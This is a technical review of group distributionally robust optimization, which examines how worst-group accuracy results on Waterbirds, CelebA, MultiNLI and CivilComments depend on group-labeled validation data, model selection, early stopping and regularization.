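# How group-labeled validation data affects reported gains in worst-group accuracy

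## Group DRO, worst-group accuracy and the standard benchmarks

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a classifier to do well on the group of examples it handles worst, rather than on average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) reported in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO, combined with strong regularization, improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points over ordinary training. Strong regularization keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. In their main comparison, the gain ranged from about 11 points on a language task to about 41 on celebrity photographs, while average accuracy fell by one to four points.

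Sagawa and colleagues selected the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a held-out set, and they did this for every method in that comparison, including ordinary training. This selection requires group labels, which record the group each held-out example belongs to. Most later papers follow the same practice. The accuracies they report therefore depend on both how the model was trained and the labels used to select it, and readers cannot tell from the accuracy alone how much the labels contributed.

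### Groups, data splits and the choice of a model

Suppose most waterbirds in a photo collection appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can then score well by recognizing only the background, but it will misclassify a mallard in a forest. The background is a spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but does not determine it. A group is the set of examples that share one class label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, one of which is waterbirds on land.

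Researchers divide a dataset into training, validation and test data. The learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to fit the training data. Researchers compare the trained models on the validation data, which are not used to fit the parameters. They use the test data only at the end, to measure the accuracy they report in the paper.

Researchers usually have many models to compare. A hyperparameter is a setting the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) or the strength of a penalty on large parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, often after each epoch (one full pass over the training data). In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 hyperparameter combinations per method and trained for 60 epochs on one of their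 datasets. At one checkpoint per epoch, that gives 3,000 candidate models per method, not counting repeat runs.

Model selection means choosing one of these candidates. Average selection picks the one with the highest average accuracy on the validation data and needs no group labels. Worst-group selection needs group labels because it picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on its own worst validation group. Either rule may pick a checkpoint from before the model has fully fitted its training data, which amounts to early stopping.

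### The two objectives and the score

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its class label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has equal weight, so a small group has little influence. In Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A model could get all 56 wrong and still classify 98.8 percent of the training set correctly.

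Group DRO replaces the average over examples with a maximum over groups. If $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, then

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The formula comes from distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss under the worst of a set of possible test distributions. If the set is very wide, training guards against distributions that nobody expects to meet. Sagawa and colleagues narrowed the set to all mixtures of the known groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst group, which is why the formula takes a maximum over groups. The worst-group loss is also an upper bound on the loss under any other mix of the same groups.

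Computing every group's loss over the full dataset before each step would be slow. The algorithm in the 2019 paper instead keeps one weight per group, with the weights summing to one, and repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a group at random and an example from it (in practice, a small batch of examples).
2. Raise that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on the example, then rescale all the weights so that they again sum to one.
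3. Take a gradient step on the model's parameters, scaled by the group's current weight.

The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gradually gives more weight to groups on which the model keeps doing badly, so their examples have more effect on the parameter updates. An earlier algorithm used only the worst group at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They proved that their algorithm converges when the loss is a convex function of the parameters. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

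Worst-group accuracy is the score that this literature reports. With $m_g$ test examples in group $g$ and $f_\theta(x)$ for the predicted class,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x_i) = y_i]$$

Worst-group accuracy is measured by counting correct predictions on test data. Group DRO optimizes it only indirectly, by minimizing a loss on training data. A model can therefore have a tiny loss on the 56 waterbirds on land in its training set and still misclassify new ones.

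### Four datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four benchmarks, two of images and two of text. Researchers usually fine-tune ResNet-50 on the image sets and BERT on the text sets.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
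| MultiNLI | Whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) |
| CivilComments, four-group version | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity (4.7%) |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, about 95 percent of each kind of bird appears on the matching background, giving 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The count table in the paper by Idrissi and colleagues reverses the Waterbirds labels, so it lists the 56 as landbirds on water.) The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly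 between the two backgrounds, and this difference from the training set matters for model selection.

The spurious attribute predicts the label better in some benchmarks than in others. In CelebA, 24 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men in the training set are blond. In MultiNLI, 76 percent of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30 percent of the rest, but only about 7 percent of pairs contain a negation word, so a model that relied on negation alone would perform poorly. The association is weaker still in CivilComments, where 16 percent of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8 percent of those that do not.

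CivilComments also has two versions, and their scores are not directly comparable. The version in the table merges eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Black, White, Christian, Muslim, other religion) into a single yes-or-no attribute. The other keeps them separate, which yields 16 groups that overlap because one comment can mention several identities. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark study of 20 algorithms, lists 148,304 training examples for this second version, with 1,003 in the smallest group. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups directly, so Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained it on the four merged groups and scored it on the 16.

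The smallest training group is not always the one with the lowest accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on MultiNLI with ERM, it correctly classified 80.4 percent of entailments with negation, the rarest group. Its worst group was neutral pairs with negation, at 67.9 percent. Worst-group accuracy can also depend on very few test examples. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, so when they are the worst group, a single photograph changes the score by more than half a percentage point.

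### Other methods in the comparisons

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, which is expensive. For CivilComments, for instance, annotators have to mark every identity each comment mentions. Several competing methods try to find the hard examples without these labels.

Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, first trains a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model on the same data, with those examples repeated several times. JTT is based on the assumption that a briefly trained model relies on the spurious attribute, so its mistakes come disproportionately from the groups where the attribute is misleading. The assumption held reasonably well on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land were 1.2 percent of the training data but 19 percent of the misclassified examples.

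Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two models together. The first model's loss favors examples it already fits well, which pushes it toward the shortcut. The second model gives extra weight to examples on which the first has high loss.

CVaR DRO, named after conditional value at risk in finance, minimizes the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest current loss. Unlike JTT's list of misclassified examples, this set changes throughout training.

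Data balancing is simpler than any of these. Subsampling discards examples once, before training, until every class or group is the same size as the smallest. Subsampling Waterbirds by group leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Reweighting keeps all the data but changes how often the algorithm draws each example, so that every class or group appears equally often on average. Both methods can balance classes, which requires only class labels, or groups, which requires group labels for the training data.

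### Where group labels enter

An experiment can use group labels on the training, validation or test data. On the training data, they make group DRO and group balancing possible. On the validation data, they make it possible to select models by worst-group accuracy for any method, including plain ERM. Every paper that reports worst-group accuracy has group labels on the test data, because the metric can't be computed without them.

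In this field, "without group labels" usually refers only to the training data. The full title of the JTT paper correctly specifies "without Training Group Information". For every method they trained, Liu and colleagues tuned all hyperparameters and chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They mention this validation set in their abstract, but the only group-label column in their results table is about the training set, and it lists "No" for JTT, LfF, CVaR DRO and ERM. Idrissi and colleagues have a similar column, though they stress in the text that "all methods require a validation set with attribute labels" for model selection.

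Later authors distinguish more carefully between group labels in the training set and group labels in the validation set. Yang and colleagues treat them as separate conditions. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) sort existing methods by whether they use group labels in training, only in validation, or in neither. They put JTT in the validation-only category, along with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network with ERM and then refits only its last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group.

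DFR uses validation labels to help train a model, as well as to choose one. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) therefore has a separate mark in its results table for methods that use part of the validation labels for more than hyperparameter tuning.

A careful table in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) can still mislead, because it lists ERM among the methods for which group labels are "unknown" in both training and validation. ERM as an algorithm uses no group labels, but the researchers picked the best checkpoint of every method, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy. They defend this as the way to keep the comparison fair. It does put all methods on the same footing, but a practitioner with no group labels would have no reliable way to reach the resulting ERM score.

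Some researchers withhold group labels from the validation data. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) relies on worst-class accuracy in its comparisons without group labels. This metric is the accuracy on the class the model handles worst, and computing it requires only class labels.

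## How held-out group labels choose the model

Worst-group selection follows the same procedure whether the models come from group DRO, JTT or ERM:

1. Draw up a list of hyperparameter settings and train a model with each.
2. Save checkpoints during training.
3. Run each checkpoint on the validation data and compute its accuracy separately for every group.
4. Note each checkpoint's lowest group accuracy.
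5. Keep the checkpoint whose lowest group accuracy is highest, and measure that one on the test data.

Papers handle the randomness of training differently. Idrissi and colleagues ran every setting five times. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* first searched for each method's best setting, then ran only that setting with three random seeds.

### A second worst-group optimization

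Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all saved checkpoints for one method, and let $\text{acc}_g(\theta)$ be the accuracy of checkpoint $\theta$ on the validation examples in group $g$. Worst-group selection returns

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{g} \; \text{acc}_g(\theta)$$

Maximizing the lowest accuracy is the same as minimizing the highest error rate, so the rule can also take the form

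$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_{g} \; \left(1 - \text{acc}_g(\theta)\right)$$

Like group DRO, selection looks for the model whose worst group does best. Group DRO follows gradients through a continuous space of parameters to reduce a loss on the training data, while selection tries every model in a finite list and compares their errors on held-out data. Selection is more direct in one respect, because it optimizes the metric that the paper will report, on examples the model has not trained on.

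A published ERM score therefore usually reflects two objectives. Training minimizes the average loss, and selection then picks the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy. Group DRO targets the worst group in both stages. If both methods use the same selection rule and have comparable candidates to choose from, comparing their scores can isolate what the robust objective adds during training, but not what selection adds, since both scores include its effect.

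On the validation data, the checkpoint the rule picks has a worst-group accuracy at least as high as that of any other candidate, including the one average selection would pick. Adding candidates can't lower this maximum. Neither guarantee holds on the test data, since a checkpoint may have scored highest by luck on a few validation examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a case from CelebA in which very small validation groups led a related rule, which uses the mean of the group accuracies, to pick a model that was not the best on the test data.

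Liu and colleagues use this logic to compare JTT with ERM. In the second round of training, JTT repeats each example the first model misclassified $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, JTT is the same as ERM, so they argue that JTT should do at least as well as ERM "given a sufficiently large validation set". The argument also requires the search to include 1, or a value that behaves like it. Idrissi and colleagues searched over values from 4 to 100, which left plain ERM out of JTT's candidates.

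### What the labels set inside "label-free" methods

For several methods, model selection determines much more than when to stop training. In JTT, it sets how long to train the first model, which determines which images that model misclassifies, and how many times to repeat those images. The search by Liu and colleagues selected 60 epochs and 100 repetitions on Waterbirds, and one epoch and 50 repetitions on CelebA. No training image had a group label, but the validation group labels determined which images JTT emphasized and how strongly.

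Group information also shaped the search grid for CVaR DRO, which trains on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. Liu and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and for CelebA they added 0.00852, the smallest group's share of the training data (1,387 blond men out of 162,770 images). They then selected this value by worst-group accuracy. A practitioner without group labels could not have computed it, although a fine enough search grid might have come close.

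Selection on validation data can also remove most of a method's effect. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) discuss AFR, which trains a model with ERM and then refits its last layer with extra weight on the examples the model handled badly. Mislabeled examples also have high losses, so when the training data contain many of them, weighting high-loss examples heavily hurts validation performance. According to Jo and colleagues, selection on CivilComments then favors nearly uniform weights, and the second stage behaves much like ERM. The results table still lists the model as AFR, even though it uses little of AFR's reweighting.

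Group DRO is also tuned using held-out group labels. Sagawa and colleagues added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size in training, because small groups tend to show a larger gap between training and test performance. They tried whole numbers from 0 to 5 for $C$, and $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds. At $C = 4$, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones. The group DRO score therefore depends on group labels both in the training loss and in the choice of $C$.

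Selection can only choose among the checkpoints that training has produced. If all of them do badly on waterbirds on land, the rule returns the least bad one. A robust training objective can therefore help by producing better checkpoints to choose from.

### Why average accuracy barely registers a small group

Average selection replaces the minimum with a weighted sum. If $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the validation data, then

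$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} p_g \, \text{acc}_g(\theta)$$

Average accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of examples, so it weights each group's accuracy by that group's share of the examples, even if those shares are unknown.

In a validation set with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a 30-point fall in accuracy on waterbirds on land would lower the average by

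$$30 \times \frac{56}{4{,}795} \approx 0.35 \text{ points}$$

A gain of half a point on landbirds on land, which are 73 percent of the data, would more than cancel it.

This can reverse the choice of model, as in the example below with two hypothetical checkpoints. The accuracies are invented, but the counts come from the real dataset.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of A (invented) | Accuracy of B (invented) |
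|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 95 | 99 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 93 | 97 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 88 | 78 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 86 | 60 |

If the validation data have the same group proportions as the training data, checkpoint A averages 94.2 percent accuracy and checkpoint B averages 97.3 percent, so selecting by average accuracy means choosing B. Selecting by worst-group accuracy means choosing A, because its accuracy on its worst group is 86 percent, compared with 60 percent for B.

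B leads by four points on each of the two large groups, which adds 3.8 points to its average. Its deficits of 10 and 26 points on the small groups subtract only 0.7. Selecting by average accuracy would still favor B if it misclassified every waterbird on land, because its average would be 96.6, compared with 94.2 for A. If B also misclassified every landbird on water, its average would fall to 93.6 and A would be selected.

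Choosing B is reasonable if future photographs will look like the training set, where 5 percent of landbirds and of waterbirds appear on the mismatched background. B would then make about 27 errors per thousand images and A about 58. If that share rises while the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds stays fixed, the two checkpoints have equal average accuracy at about 23 percent, and above that A's is higher.

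A selection rule can't determine which mixture of groups will appear at test time, so it has to rely on an assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, make this point about domain generalization, where a model trains on data from some sources and must work on data from another. They argue that choosing a model requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, so model selection is part of the learning problem, and an algorithm without a strategy for choosing its hyperparameters "remains incomplete". Worst-group selection assumes that any mixture of the known groups might occur, so the choice is based on the weakest group, which the group labels identify. Average selection assumes that the validation mixture will persist.

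### The balanced validation set of Waterbirds

The example assumed that the validation data had the training set's proportions. The real validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Its 1,199 images are 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, 133 waterbirds on land and 133 waterbirds on water.

On these proportions, checkpoint A averages 91.1 percent and checkpoint B 86.3 percent, so selecting by average accuracy now picks A, as worst-group selection does. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, the fallback in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, also switches from B on the skewed proportions to A on the balanced ones. A 30-point fall in accuracy on waterbirds on land would now lower average accuracy by 3.3 points, more than nine times as much as before.

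In this second case, the person selecting the model uses no group labels, but group information still affects the selection because whoever built the validation set used those labels to control how many birds of each kind went on each background. Liu and colleagues recognize both routes, writing that existing methods generally depend either on tuning for group accuracy or on a group-balanced validation set.

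When Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, they emphasized that its validation set was not a random split of the training data, as it typically would be in practice. They chose a different split partly because the dataset is small, and a random one would have left too few examples of the rare groups to estimate accuracy on them. With the training proportions, 1,199 validation images would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and each would count for about seven percentage points of that group's accuracy. They also wanted to compare ERM, reweighting and group DRO with a stable set of hyperparameters, and they expected tuning by worst-group accuracy to be "more challenging and noisy" if the validation data were skewed like the training data.

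Those are sound reasons for a benchmark meant to compare training methods. They also mean that Waterbirds results reflect more favorable conditions for model selection than a practitioner would have with a random slice of the training data.

An experiment by Jo and colleagues suggests how much the composition of the validation data can affect worst-group accuracy. Their method, POTER, weights each training image by how well it matches a reference set taken from the validation data, so images from regions that are overrepresented relative to that set receive less weight. The standard version uses validation group labels to build the reference set from the 599 images in the two groups with misleading backgrounds, and it selects the model by worst-group accuracy. It reached 90.9 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A second version, which used the entire validation set as the reference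 and selected the model by average accuracy, reached 89.3 percent without using group labels at either step.

Jo and colleagues attribute this result in part to the balanced coverage of groups in the validation split, which seems right, since half of the "unlabeled" reference consisted of birds on mismatched backgrounds. Because they changed the reference set and the selection rule together, the 1.6-point difference does not measure the effect of either one alone. The result shows that a method can use no group labels on Waterbirds and still rely heavily on a validation split that someone else balanced using knowledge of the groups.

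### Two different averages

The balanced split makes "average accuracy" ambiguous on this dataset. The test set is balanced in the same way, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, according to *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models. A plain test average therefore measures accuracy when the background carries no information about the bird. To report average accuracy for the original, skewed mixture, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the same weighting, after selecting its model by worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set.

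If a researcher applies the same reweighting to the validation data before selecting a model, the invented checkpoints again score 94.2 and 97.3, and B wins. The reweighted average gives birds on mismatched backgrounds 5 percent of the weight, compared with 50 percent in the plain average. Computing it also requires group labels, so it is a poor stand-in for selection without them. The ambiguity about which average was used affects how to interpret the steep losses that Liu and colleagues measured on Waterbirds when they tuned by average accuracy. Those losses would show that even a balanced validation set does not reliably protect the worst group if the average was plain, but would provide little evidence about the effect of balance if it was reweighted.

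Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the term "oracle" for selecting models on data from the test domain, and recommend that papers label such results. Model selection on Waterbirds is close to this practice because the validation set has the same mixture of groups as the test set, which the training data would not have revealed. Researchers do, however, keep the test images themselves out of selection.

### The other benchmarks

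Sagawa and colleagues could rebalance Waterbirds only because they were generating the images themselves. They could not produce more blond men for CelebA and kept its standard validation split. For MultiNLI, they enlarged the validation set instead. They pooled the available sentence pairs, shuffled them and assigned 20 percent to validation and 30 percent to testing, rather than the usual 5 percent each, so that they could estimate accuracy on rare groups. A larger random split contains more examples of a rare group but does not change the group's share of the data, and therefore its weight in the average.

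The table applies the 30-point fall to the smallest group in each validation set. The counts in the first three rows come from Jo and colleagues. The MultiNLI count is an estimate, assuming the random split preserved the training proportions.

| Validation set | Smallest group | Share of validation data | Effect of a 30-point fall on the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 133 waterbirds on land (tied with waterbirds on water) | 11.1% | 3.3 points |
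| CelebA | 182 blond men | 0.9% | 0.27 points |
| CivilComments, 16-group version | 162 toxic comments that mention another religion | 0.4% | 0.11 points |
| MultiNLI | About 600 entailments with a negation word | 0.7% | 0.22 points |

Outside Waterbirds, then, a collapse in accuracy on the smallest group would lower the average by less than a third of a point. Ordinary differences between checkpoints on the large groups can easily outweigh that. On CelebA, for instance, non-blond women and non-blond men make up 85 percent of the validation images, so a gain of a third of a point on those two groups would offset a 30-point fall among blond men.

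## Why stopping time and regularization decide the result

Selecting a checkpoint by worst-group accuracy only helps if the checkpoints differ in worst-group accuracy. They differ widely, mainly because some fit the training data more closely than others. A large network such as ResNet-50 can learn to classify all 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The ERM loss and the group DRO loss are then both close to zero, which leaves almost no loss for group DRO to reduce.

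### What zero training loss leaves to correct

The loss on an example is never negative, so a small average loss forces every group's loss to be small too. If the average over all $n$ examples is $\varepsilon$, the total is $n\varepsilon$, and no group can contribute more than the total. For every group $g$, then,

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) \;\le\; \frac{n}{n_g}\,\varepsilon$$

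For waterbirds on land, $n/n_g$ is 4,795/56, or about 86, so if the average loss is 0.0001, that group's loss is at most about 0.0086. If the average loss is zero, every group's loss is zero, so a model that reaches zero loss on the ERM objective also minimizes the group DRO objective.

Sagawa and colleagues concluded that poor worst-group accuracy is a problem of generalization. Their ERM models classified at least 99.9 percent of every training group correctly but still did badly on new examples from the worst group. The generalization gap, which is the difference between training and test performance, was small on average but large for rare groups. Group DRO acts on the training loss, so it cannot close that gap.

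They tested this by training both methods to convergence with standard settings, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. They then tried two ways of preventing a perfect fit. One was a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was to stop training after a fixed number of epochs, one for the image datasets and three for MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

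| Training | Dataset | ERM, training data | ERM, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| To convergence | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| To convergence | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
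| Short run | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Short run | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Short run | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

(Some short runs have higher test than training accuracy, probably because the training figure includes predictions from early in the epoch, before the model had learned much.)

On CelebA, the benefit of group labels depends on when training stops. At convergence, group DRO and ERM both have a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent, so labeling the groups of 162,770 training images gave no improvement. After one epoch, group DRO reaches 88.3 percent and ERM reaches 25.0 percent.

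For ERM, however, regularization lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. A model that cannot fit every example has to get some wrong, and the average loss is lowest when those examples come from small groups. In the Waterbirds training set, ERM correctly classified 4 of the 56 waterbirds on land (7.1 percent) after one epoch, and 20 of them (35.7 percent) under the strong penalty. This problem is hard to detect from average accuracy. On CelebA, the penalty raised ERM's average test accuracy from 94.8 to 95.8 percent while its worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1 to 37.8 percent.

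The two objectives lead to different models only while the model still makes training errors. In that case, group DRO spreads the errors so that no group has a very high loss, and most of this effect carries over to the test data because the generalization gap is smaller.

Even with a strong penalty, the group DRO model for Waterbirds was 15.4 points less accurate on test than on training data for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. The group-size adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ compensates for this imbalance. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by about three points, but only from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA. Early stopping worked on MultiNLI, but none of the seven penalty strengths that Sagawa and colleagues tried there, from 0.01 to 10, clearly improved on having no penalty.

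### The Waterbirds exception

Sagawa and colleagues describe the converged models as performing similarly, which is fair for CelebA and MultiNLI but not for Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, both methods classify every training image correctly at convergence, yet group DRO scores 76.9 percent on the worst test group and ERM scores 60.0 percent.

If waterbirds on land were the worst group for both, the 16.9-point difference is about 108 of that group's 642 test images, which is too many to be explained by the choice of test images. The comparison includes no repeated runs, so variation between training runs might explain some of the difference. Idrissi and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.4 points across five runs of group DRO on Waterbirds.

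A more likely explanation is that sharing the same best solutions, which is all the zero-loss argument establishes for the two objectives, does not guarantee that the two methods reach the same one. Many different parameter settings classify all 4,795 images correctly. Group DRO gives waterbirds on land extra weight in the early epochs, while their loss is still high, and that may steer the model toward features of the bird before it starts to memorize. The group weights can also go on having some effect after accuracy reaches 100 percent, because the usual classification loss approaches zero without reaching it.

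### Why weights fade and deletions last

Suppose a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly and is trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss without regularization. Its parameters then keep growing, and its decision boundary converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest training examples is largest. Those examples, called support vectors, determine where the boundary lies.

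Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting leaves this solution unchanged, provided every weight is positive. To see why, let $m_i$ measure how far example $i$ lies on the correct side of the boundary, scaled by the size of the parameters. Once $m_i$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m_i}$. Giving the example a weight $q_i$ changes this to

$$q_i\, e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \log q_i)}$$

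The weight therefore acts like a fixed shift of $\log q_i$ in the margin. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by about 62 to 1, and the logarithm of 62 is about 4.1. A shift of 4.1 matters a lot when $m_i$ is 2 but hardly at all when it is 500, so the weights lose their influence as training continues and the margins grow.

Subsampling is different because it deletes examples. If some of them were support vectors, the maximum-margin boundary moves, and longer training does not move it back.

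Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an artificial dataset that has one spurious feature, one core feature that determines the class, and 1,200 noise features. A model trained with plain ERM learned to separate the large groups by the spurious feature, which was the quickest to learn, and used the noise to memorize the examples in the small groups. That worked on the training data but failed on new examples. Subsampling the groups removed the association between the spurious feature and the class, so the model relied on the core feature. Reweighting the groups also worked, but only when they stopped training at the right moment, because worst-group accuracy on the test data declined after that.

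The maximum-margin result describes the limit of training, which may take longer to reach than anyone trains. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, studied last-layer retraining, which is close to the setting of the theory because it fits only a linear classifier on fixed features. Convergence to the maximum-margin solution was so slow that it could not explain the method's accuracy. The theory therefore predicts that weighting loses its effect as training continues, but not how much effect remains after a run of ordinary length. This is consistent with group DRO keeping an advantage after 300 epochs on a small dataset like Waterbirds.

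### Removing regularization from the search

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much each method depends on regularization by repeating the model selection with only weakly regularized models as candidates. These models used the lowest weight decay in the search (0.0001; weight decay has much the same effect as an $\ell_2$ penalty) and no early stopping. The figures below are worst-group test accuracies averaged over the four benchmarks.

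| Method | Full search | Change under weak regularization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | −9.4 | 64.1 |
| JTT | 74.1 | −9.9 | 64.2 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | −6.5 | 69.7 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | −8.5 | 61.1 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | −12.0 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | −1.5 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | −10.3 | 70.2 |

Group subsampling loses almost no accuracy, as the linear argument suggests, and moves from second place to first, seven points ahead of group DRO. Class subsampling loses 8.5 points even though it also deletes examples. Deleting examples changes the solution, but it only helps if the shortcut no longer predicts the label in the remaining data, and most waterbirds in a class-balanced set can still appear on water.

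ERM loses 9.4 points and group DRO loses 10.3, so group DRO's lead shrinks only from 7.0 points to 6.1. On these averages, being able to choose when to stop and how strongly to regularize improves each method's worst-group accuracy more than switching from ERM to group DRO does.

That comparison is consistent with the tie on CelebA at convergence, because "no early stopping" meant 60 or 360 epochs for the image models but only seven for the text models, which may not have come close to zero training loss. In the full search, Group DRO had its largest advantage on MultiNLI, a text dataset. Idrissi and colleagues report the restricted results only as averages, which don't show how much of the remaining 6.1 points comes from MultiNLI.

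### Rare examples repeated too often

Idrissi and colleagues plot training curves that average the five best runs for each method and dataset. In these curves, worst-group accuracy peaks early and then declines for group DRO, group reweighting and class reweighting. It stays more stable through long training with group subsampling, especially on Waterbirds.

The best stopping point varied widely by method. On Waterbirds, the best group DRO runs stopped after an average of 6 epochs out of a possible 360, and the best group reweighting runs after 3. The best ERM runs continued for 257 epochs and the best group subsampling runs for 175. These stopping points are noisy. Across the five best hyperparameter settings, group DRO's stopping point averaged 23 epochs, with a standard deviation of 27.

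Comparing stopping times in epochs can be misleading because group subsampling keeps only 224 Waterbirds images, which makes its epochs about a twentieth as long as group DRO's. All three methods used batches of four images, so 175 epochs of group subsampling and 6 epochs of group DRO are similar in length, at about 9,800 and 7,200 gradient steps. ERM trained for much longer, taking more than 300,000 steps.

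The methods also differ in how often the model trains on each rare example. On CelebA, group reweighting draws a quarter of its examples from the 1,387 blond men, so each appears about 29 times per epoch, compared with once under group subsampling. Over 60 epochs, each appears roughly 1,760 times instead of 60, which gives the reweighted model far more opportunity to memorize individual faces.

Stopping early limits this repetition, and it also makes reweighting resemble subsampling. The sampler draws with replacement, so in a short run it covers all the rare examples many times but only some of the common ones. If it draws $k$ times from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples it has drawn is

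$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

Idrissi and colleagues write that their best group reweighting run on CelebA stops after 3 epochs, having seen 44 percent of the majority examples. These figures conflict with each other and with their table of selected hyperparameters, which lists 6.2 epochs. By the formula, a run sees 44 percent of the largest group after one epoch, about 82 percent after 3, and about 97 percent after 6.2. The resemblance holds for very short runs but is weak at the stopping point listed for CelebA. It is stronger on Waterbirds, where the selected 3 epochs cover about 64 percent of the landbirds on land.

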